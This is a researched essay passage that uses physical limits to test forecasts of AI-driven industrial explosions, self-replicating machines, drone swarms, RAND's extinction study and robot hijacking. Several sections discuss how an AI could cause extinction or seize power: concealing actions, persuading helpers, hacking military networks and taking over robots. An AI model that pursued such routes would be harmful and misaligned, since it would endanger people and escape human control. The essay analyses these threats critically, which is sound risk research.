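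Power lines and batteries have much longer payback times than the film. With storage for the night and a 1,000-kilometre line, the payback time rises to 10.4 days. Factories lengthen it further, because most machines in a fast-growing economy are new and have made few products over which to spread what it took to build them. If the stock grows by 10 per cent a day, the average machine is ten days old.

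| Power system | Energy payback | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's solar power, from US industrial accounts | 1.6 years | 13 months |
| Today's large solar installations | about 1 year | 8 months |
| Binder's thin film, with line and storage | 10.4 days | 7 days |
| The same, counting factories and production delays | – | 16 days |
| The same film, line and storage, if materials took only the minimum energy chemistry allows | 3.4 days | 2.4 days |

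Binder's system exists only on paper, and an AI model helped with the design and estimated the size of the factories. The battery's catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would need to last a year. Known reserves of caesium and iodine, which the film uses, are enough for around 100 terawatts, five or six times the power the world uses now. Binder suggests seawater as another source of iodine, and designs without caesium. Binder also expects that robots and chips could be harder to copy quickly than power systems, because their supply chains are longer. The 16 days is therefore a lower bound on the doubling time of one sector, and a forecast that the whole economy will approach it needs separate evidence about the other sectors.

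### How fast forecasters expect an economy to copy itself

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how quickly a whole economy could double its output if AI systems and robots did all the work. It takes US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and uses a method devised by John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. By this estimate, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. The actual economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because there would be no workers for the extra factories.

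Making robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changes Binder's result, since they are a small share of output. How the factories run matters more. *Part 4* estimates a doubling time of about seven months by assuming that factories run at emergency rates and leave out equipment that serves only human workers. Switching that economy to today's solar power lengthens the doubling time to 17 months. Growth also starts slowly in Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, where electricity supply takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

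This estimate uses production methods that already exist, which is an advantage. Its weak premise is that machines can do every job in those 402 industries. Commenters on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* also debated oil, which Binder agrees would run short after the economy had grown severalfold. Plants can make oil from coal or gas, but they would have to do so on a far larger scale.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, gave a faster estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. His argument has four steps:

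1. By weight, the car industry could turn out about a billion human-sized robots a year.
2. Until there are enough robots, AI systems could direct ordinary workers through headsets and phones.
3. A robot that costs $50,000 and does work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year pays for itself in months.
4. An industry that doubles every year has to recover the cost of a factory in about one year instead of ten, which makes capital about ten times as expensive. Shulman expects savings from scale, automation and better designs to cancel this.

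Shulman concludes that the doubling time would start at less than a year and fall to a few months. The fourth step matters most, because a $50,000 robot that does $300,000 of work a year pays for itself in two months, but at ten times the cost it would take 20 months. That whole difference comes from Shulman's tenfold saving, which he estimates instead of deriving. He also warns that financial returns and physical copying will diverge, since a robot's wages are a poor guide to how much robot-making equipment it can produce.

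Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe three stages of growth in *The industrial explosion* (2025). First, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold. Then robot factories take over, which could copy themselves about once a year with existing technology. Finally, nanotechnology could cut the doubling time to days or weeks. The yearly figure agrees with Binder's, but the last stage depends on machines that nobody has built.

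AI 2027, a fictional scenario, gives a production figure instead of a doubling time. During 2028, its leading AI company buys and converts car factories, and output is on course to reach a million robots a month, ranging from humanoids to assembly-line machines. The authors have since revised their dates for the AI milestones. This changes when the growth would start but not how fast it would be.

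### What robot makers have managed

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

These are estimates by Denain and Rivière, who also count 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. If the humanoid trend held, makers would build about 64,000 humanoids in 2026. Denain and Rivière do not expect it to last, because most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity. Robotic arms, which already do paid work in large numbers, show much slower growth. Deloitte puts annual sales of industrial robots at roughly 500,000, with no growth since 2021.

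The scenario's million robots a month is 12 million a year. If current trends continued to the end of 2027, with growth in humanoid production slowing somewhat, makers would produce about 1.4 million humanoids, four-legged robots and arms a year. Reaching 12 million within the following year would take nearly a ninefold increase. The fastest wartime expansion in Denain and Rivière's comparison was in American synthetic rubber, where production grew 4.65-fold a year. If demand surged suddenly at the end of 2027, they consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030. They assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, so their range is not an upper limit on what a superintelligent system could organise.

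Parts are a bigger obstacle than weight. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Manufacturers make about 17 million of the main types a year. Shulman's billion robots would need at least 20 billion, more than a thousand times that number. Existing supplies of two types would limit humanoids to about 500,000 a year even if no other industry bought any. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, because making reducers doesn't require clean rooms or the precision of chip manufacture.

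Construction time also slows growth. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes sceptics who expect factory building and regulation to stretch the transition over decades. Denain and Rivière report that a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries. If a factory's payback time is τ and its copy takes a further time *L* to build, the growth rate *r* satisfies

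*r*τe^(*rL*) = 1

This pessimistically assumes that the whole cost comes before building starts. With a payback time of one year, it gives these doubling times.

| Time to build a factory | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| 9 months | 13 months |
| 2 years | 20 months |

Construction at present speeds therefore rules out doubling every few months unless the payback time is much shorter than a year, but it doesn't stretch a yearly doubling to decades. Regulation could do that if governments chose to stop the building. Binder doubts that every government would keep blocking the factories, because any country that allowed them would soon be far richer than its neighbours.

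The remaining objection concerns skills. Binder replies that robot bodies are already adequate, since people have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the 1940s. But robots struggled to open a jar at the 2026 games in Beijing, which suggests that control still falls short. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, workers released from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran out. This argument works if the remaining tasks are easy to learn, but former office workers could not quickly run 20 times as many chip plants.

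### What bacteria and algae prove

Living things copy themselves much faster than factories do, and Shulman treats them as evidence that fast self-copying is physically possible. On the podcast he cites bacteria that divide every 20 to 60 minutes on rich food, cyanobacteria that double in a day on sunlight, and fruit flies that have hundreds of offspring in a few weeks. Binder puts the doubling time of the fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae at a couple of hours.

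In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objects that larger and more complex organisms double more slowly. Human populations grow by at most about 4 per cent a year, doubling in 17 years. Shulman agrees but attributes the trend to limited food and the time it takes to learn. With unlimited feed, breeders have produced chickens that outgrow wild adults within six weeks. Children also take years to learn, whereas an AI system can copy everything it has learned to every new machine.

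*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, gives a scaling argument for this trend. Parts in a larger machine have further to travel at the same speed, so copying time should grow in proportion to length, and therefore as the cube root of mass. Comparing a bacterium that doubles in 500 seconds with a 60-kilogram person gives an exponent of 0.36, close to the predicted one third. Extending the cube-root rule from a person to a 10,000-tonne factory gives a doubling time of about 950 years, but wartime industry doubled its output within months, so this can't be a limit on factories. The rule applies to machines of one design, whereas a factory uses many arms at once and buys finished parts.

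*What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) puts the fastest bacterial doubling time at about 500 seconds and the energy needed at about 10,000 joules per gram of cells. A kilogram of bacteria doubling at that rate would therefore use about 20,000 watts. Strong sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night, so the kilogram would need all the light falling on 100 square metres. These bacteria grow so fast only because something else has already made their food. In extreme environments, bacteria can take on the order of a thousand years to double, almost a hundred million times as long.

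Algae grow on sunlight, so crowding slows them. Dry algae store about 20 million joules per kilogram. If they capture 5 per cent of the sunlight, they add about 43 grams per square metre per day. A film of 43 grams per square metre can therefore double in a day, while a layer of one kilogram per square metre needs more than three weeks. Once algae cover the surface, their growth stops being exponential, and the same holds for any self-copying machine powered by sunlight.

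If a single cell and its descendants doubled every day unchecked, they would outweigh all life on Earth in about 100 days. Shading, predators and shortages prevent this. *Grey goo is unlikely* notes that a lack of iron often limits algae and bacteria. Algae prove that a machine can copy itself within hours using sunlight, air, water and trace minerals, but not that it could keep this up across the open sea or while doing other work. Binder points out that algae can't generate electricity, hold a large rigid shape or move energy over long distances.

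A reader's comment under *The industrial explosion* suggests a way to combine fast growth with large size. Engineers would grow small creatures as fast as fruit flies, which can double their mass in one to three days, then merge them into large biological robots through something like metamorphosis. No known energy limit rules this out, but insects reorganise one body at a time, and no living thing merges bodies on that scale.

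### Machines smaller than a cell

Microscopic machines would have to copy themselves to be of much use. In 2001, the chemist Richard Smalley calculated that a machine placing a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to assemble a mole of atoms, which for carbon is 12 grams. But at that rate a machine made of a billion atoms could copy itself in one second, and a minute of doubling would produce more than enough machines.

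Smalley, who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering carbon-60, thought such machines were impossible for two reasons. The fingers holding the atoms would themselves be made of atoms, so there would not be room for all the fingers needed around each reaction. The atoms would also stick to the fingers. The engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed the machines in the 1980s, replied in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003 that his designs did not use fingers to hold single atoms. They would bring reactive molecules together in the right place, as ribosomes do when building proteins. Smalley answered that biological machines of this kind work in water, which limits what they can make.

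Ribosomes show that a machine can assemble molecules by holding them in position, so Smalley's argument about fingers can't rule out every design. But ribosomes make proteins in water, so they don't prove that a machine could make diamond in a vacuum.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has suggested that a hostile AI could build "diamondoid bacteria" that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares use the example of living cells to argue that a superintelligence could design better molecular machines than evolution has. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 essay by a physicist who writes as titotal, examines the laboratory evidence with help from Philip Moriarty, a nanoscientist at the University of Nottingham, and argues that experiments have come nowhere near building such a machine.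 Yudkowsky has since tended to write about "covalently bonded" bacteria, but critics object that ordinary bacteria are already full of covalent bonds, so the phrase doesn't identify what would be new.

The energy floor can't settle this dispute. A diamond film one micrometre thick weighs 3.5 grams per square metre. If it takes 100 million joules per kilogram to make and captures a fifth of the sunlight, it recovers that energy in about two and a half hours. Energy limits therefore allow diamondoid bacteria to double as fast as the best algae, but hold them to about 35 grams of new material per square metre per day, roughly what algae manage. It is still unclear whether anyone can build the first one. The evidence favours the sceptics about present technology, but is much weaker on what a superintelligence could do with years to work on it.

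### Heat as a ceiling

All the energy that machines use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) quotes the climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who calculated in the 1960s that if energy use kept growing at its rate then, it would in less than two hundred years release heat comparable to the energy from the sun. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, puts the sunlight that reaches the Earth at 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach 1 per cent of the sunlight in less than seven years.

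Shulman thinks the Earth might sustain energy use equal to 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight it receives, which is nine or ten doublings from today. Solar panels add less heat than nuclear or fossil power, because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway, but the area they need doubles each time their output doubles. With either kind of power, yearly doubling could last about a decade on Earth before it had to slow down or move into space.

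The heat from microscopic machines could also reveal their spread. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) studied machines that copy themselves by consuming living matter, and assumed that they would use about 100 million joules per kilogram converted. Freitas estimated that if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to finish. As a check, the Earth's living matter has a dry mass of about 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting it takes 10²³ joules. Over 20 months, this averages 3.7 watts for each square metre of the Earth, which is about the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Finishing in two months would release ten times as much heat per second, so machines that spread faster are easier to detect.

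Peter McCluskey pointed out that this argument is based on the machines converting all the matter they take in. If they turned a tenth of it into copies and stored the rest unprocessed, they could spread about ten times as fast while producing the same heat. He argued that the limit should be calculated from the least energy needed to disable living things. The mistake resembles the one in Bickerton's argument against Moon rockets. Solar-powered machines would avoid most of the heat limit, but they would have to spread out in the light, where they would be visible.

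## Bounding forecasts of catastrophe: what physical limits rule out and what they leave open

Nobody has yet built a machine that copies itself, so most detailed forecasts of an AI catastrophe rely on things that already exist, such as weapons, laboratories, factories and hired workers. In these forecasts, physical limits still constrain how much harm a weapon or chemical can do, whoever uses it.

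The fullest attempt to work out such limits is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which the American research organisation RAND published in May 2025. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

### RAND's test of the extinction claim

Vermeer's team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They then tried to disprove it. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction, and they asked whether an AI could kill everyone without considering whether it would try.

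Extinction is easier to bound than most catastrophes because it has a numerical threshold. About 8 billion people are alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. A method that spares one person in a million would leave about 8,000 people, so by that estimate it would not cause extinction.

The team examined three threats. The table gives the main quantities they compared and their conclusions, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes from the report.

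| Scenario | Quantities compared | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Effects of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, against the ash from the meteor that killed the dinosaurs and the area of the world's farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | More than 800,000 survivors of a disease that kills 99.99 per cent of people, against the few thousand needed for recovery | Possible; the team could not say how likely |
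| Deliberate warming | A few hundred million tonnes of very potent greenhouse gases, against the larger mass of plastic that industry makes each year | A true extinction threat, but with an unclear role for AI |

Of the three results, the nuclear one is closest to a physical bound. The world has about 48 million square kilometres of farmland, so each warhead would have to make 4,000 square kilometres unusable, with no overlap. Vermeer says there are not enough warheads to do this. The comparison with the meteor is weaker evidence because nobody knows the smallest amount of ash that would kill everyone. Producing less ash than the meteor did therefore doesn't guarantee that people would survive. But small mammals lived through the meteor's aftermath without stored food, which is some reason for optimism.

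For pathogens, the arithmetic shows only how close a disease would have to come to killing everyone. Vermeer's team thought that deliberate design could probably get that close, and that the main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves and an AI would have to reach them too. How well they would isolate themselves depends on human behaviour, which no physical constant describes. Vermeer's article calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, a firmer judgement than the one in the team's report.

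The calculation does not rule out the warming scenario. The comparison with plastic shows that industry can make that mass of material, but not that anyone could do it unnoticed. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported an unexplained rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of one banned gas. Releasing 300 million tonnes over 30 years would add nearly 800 times that amount each year. The difficult part is therefore concealment, and physical limits do not determine how well an AI could manage it.

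The report calls the warming scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", so the physical findings are less reassuring than the article's message that extinction would be very hard to bring about. The team also acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine several methods. The people best placed to survive one disaster may be badly placed to survive another, so limits on each of the three methods do not establish a limit on all three combined.

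### What the AI would need

According to Vermeer, an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all four of these:

1. the aim of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
4. the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had gone

He thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

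Robot bodies matter most for the last requirement. The world's energy industries employ more than 65 million people, while manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If an AI killed everyone today, its electricity would soon fail. This is a real physical limit, but it is likely to weaken. An AI would need to maintain only its own data centres, their power supply and the factories that make spare parts, a far smaller job than running the whole economy. The number of robots could also grow quickly, so any forecast that relies on this limit should state the period for which it holds.

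### The objection that conquest takes far fewer deaths

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on dangers to human survival, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. RAND's limits indeed don't cover methods that nobody has analysed.

Its main objection is that conquerors seldom kill all their opponents. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the population. An AI that had gained control over people in this way could drive them extinct later, by any means and at any speed. It could also pay people to do any manual work it needed.

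The Rotterdam figure understates what conquest takes. German troops were already deep inside the Netherlands, and their commanders threatened to bomb other cities. A small number of deaths was enough because a large force backed the threat, and an AI would need people or machines that could serve as such a force.

One reader defended RAND, saying the team had deliberately studied only methods capable of causing extinction, and asked the critics for a concrete counterexample. The critics replied that control over a population makes killing it easy even with simple technology, as past genocides have shown. The two sides are arguing about different quantities. RAND's team calculated how many people a method would leave alive, and we can infer little from that number about how many an AI would have to kill to take control. A forecast of takeover therefore needs its own calculation, starting from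 the force required to make people obey.

### *Slaughterbots* and its critics

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, released a short film called *Slaughterbots*. It shows tiny drones that recognise a person's face, fly to their head and set off a small explosive charge. Terrorists get hold of the drones and kill large numbers of people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asks for a ban on such weapons at the end of the film. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, has called swarms of these drones a "poor man's weapon of mass destruction", according to Fortune (2022).

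Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, replied within weeks. CNAS (2017), the Washington research institute where he worked, carries his verdict that the film is "very much science fiction". Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his reasons. He accepted that the technology was available, but said that the film depended on four doubtful assumptions:

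- Governments will mass-produce tiny armed drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No defence against them works.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought something as simple as chicken wire could stop the film's drones, but he conceded that nobody could keep terrorists from getting the technology for crude home-made versions.

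In a reply summarised in Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues argued that countries have reasons to build large drone forces, that defence is difficult, and that terrorists could obtain enough drones for a coordinated attack. CNAS (2018) quotes Scharre's final reply, in which he said that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, as much for political and institutional reasons as for engineering ones. Scharre also mentioned a recent attack by 13 home-made drones on a Russian air base in Syria, and predicted more like it.

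In 2018, Turchin tried to calculate a limit. He assumed a population of ten billion and one perfectly effective drone per person. At 30 dollars each, the drones would cost 300 billion dollars, which he considered out of reach even for a superpower. This bound is weak, since the United States now spends about three times as much on its armed forces every year, and Turchin expected drone prices to fall.

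Range gives a stronger limit. Turchin put the battery life of small drones at about ten minutes and their reach at one or two kilometres. With a reach of two kilometres, covering all the land outside Antarctica would take more than ten million launch points. With a reach of 15 kilometres, it would still take at least 190,000, spread across every country. Turchin concluded that drone swarms alone are unlikely to cause extinction, though they could help bring down civilisation in a world war. This calculation limits only a worldwide attack, because short range does not protect a single city from drones that are already nearby.

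### What drone warfare shows

The war in Ukraine has since tested several of these assumptions. Russia and Ukraine have used millions of drones, which cause up to 70 to 80 per cent of casualties according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. The number of drones is therefore no longer hypothetical, but each one achieves much less than Turchin's model assumed. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small drones in 2025, and by its own count Russia lost about 400,000 soldiers killed or wounded that year. If drones caused three-quarters of those casualties, Ukraine used up to 15 drones for each casualty they caused. Many of the drones attacked vehicles and equipment, and the soldiers had cover and defences that civilians would lack, so this ratio does not apply directly to an attack on a city.

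Choussat (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, gives the typical flight time of a small attack drone as about 15 minutes. Some have flown more than 60 kilometres past the front line with added wings, which avoid the energy demand of hovering, as they did for the parcel drone. Limited range still confines most small drones to a strip along the front unless something larger carries them.

Choussat reports that jamming, nets, guns and other drones stop 75 per cent of some types of drone from reaching their targets. But the remaining quarter has been enough to decide battles. Ukrainians have hung nets over miles of road, much as Scharre's remark about chicken wire would suggest. Jamming cuts a drone's radio link or confuses its satellite navigation, so it does little against drones that trail a fibre-optic cable or steer themselves.

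Most attack drones still have a human pilot, with software taking over for the last part of the flight, but this is changing. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports a Ukrainian test two years earlier of drones set to destroy anything in a given area.

Choussat argues that autonomy is easier to achieve in a weapon meant to kill indiscriminately than in a battlefield drone, which has to tell enemies from friends and real vehicles from decoys. He therefore expects swarms able to threaten whole cities to become widely available within roughly 5 to 15 years, without any new technology. He also thinks defences would struggle to protect a city, because they have to cover all of it while an attacker can choose where to strike.

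Readers of another version of Choussat's essay, *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, disputed who would use such weapons. Some replied that a large attack would cost millions of dollars, need repeated testing, and be hard to hide from border guards and intelligence services. Others pointed out that a group that only wanted to kill people already has simpler ways to do it. Choussat answered that prices will collapse once armies order autonomous drones in bulk, and that apart from a nuclear bomb, no cargo of similar size could threaten as much of a city. He thinks the main customers would be weak states that want a deterrent.

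The war has weakened Scharre's assumption that governments would not mass-produce small lethal drones more than it has weakened his other three, although governments have built these drones to fight armies. His confidence in defences looks partly right. In July 2026, people still disagreed about whether terrorists could mount an attack on the scale shown in the film, and the physical limits on drones do not settle the question.

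### Sorting the claims

Forecasts of catastrophe make very different demands on machines, so it helps to ask what a claim needs before trying to bound it.

| What the claim needs | Examples | What physical bounds can settle |
|---|---|---|
| A machine beyond known limits | Microscopic machines that spread across the world, battery drones that cross oceans | Range, heat and speed of growth, and sometimes the whole claim |
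| Known machines in large numbers | Drone swarms, a robot workforce that could keep an AI running | How many, how heavy, how far they reach and how soon industry could make them |
| No new body | Deceiving officials, hiring people, taking over existing machines or networks | Only the size of the harm, such as the ash from a nuclear war |

Bounds are most useful against claims about extraordinary machines. Even the ideal battery drone that could hover for 2.6 hours would cover only about 140 kilometres at 15 metres per second, so it can't cross an ocean without wings, sunlight or a ship. Multiplying out the numbers also catches mistakes. Turchin repeats an estimate that 50 billion flying robots of 200 micrograms each, enough to threaten everyone, would fit in a single suitcase, but they would weigh 10 tonnes. This rules out the suitcase but not the robots themselves, since midges not much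 heavier already fly and find people to bite.

If a forecast of catastrophe depends on building a known machine in large numbers, forecasters can watch for the factories it would require. At the 2025 rate of 16 million a year, making ten billion drones would take more than 600 years. But factories produce over a billion smartphones a year, and a drone is not much harder to make. The need for factories therefore limits how quickly a government could build such a force unnoticed, though it does not show whether any government would want one.

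Physical limits on robots do not constrain forecasts of catastrophe that require no new robots. If an AI persuaded an official to launch a missile, the damage would depend on the missile's range and explosive power, not on whether the AI had a body. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways in which using AI in and around nuclear weapons and their command systems could add to the danger. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* argues that autonomous weapons could make wars, including nuclear ones, more likely to start or escalate. The number of people a drone can kill does not limit that effect.

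Many forecasts combine several of these claims. Suppose someone predicts that an AI will seize power by hacking military networks, hold it with drones, and then replace human workers with robots. Physical limits can help us estimate how many drones it would take to police a country and how soon factories could supply the robots, but they don't bound the hacking. The forecast may therefore have a firm earliest date for replacing workers but not for seizing power.

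### Taking over robots that already exist

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), which followed the extinction report by four months and shares two of its authors, considers an AI that takes over existing robots. It warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from hostile control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues) reports on RAND exercises about a similar emergency, in which an AI controls robots, drones and infrastructure such as water and power.

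The number of robots is a poor measure of this danger, because most of them are small and weak. A 4-kilogram robot vacuum cleaner moving at 0.3 metres per second has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, while a 2,000-kilogram driverless car at motorway speed has about 900,000 joules. A forecast about hijacked robots should therefore give their mass, speed and strength as well as their number.

A robot's physical limits can also serve as a safeguard, since a hijacker can change its software from a distance but not its motors. Vermeer and colleagues recommend designing robots for particular jobs and banning the riskiest combinations of abilities. They worry most about a robot that moves well, has skilful hands and carries a powerful computer. They admit that such restrictions could cost manufacturers business. Limits that exist only in software offer much less protection. Spot, for example,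 became faster when it was given a new controller.
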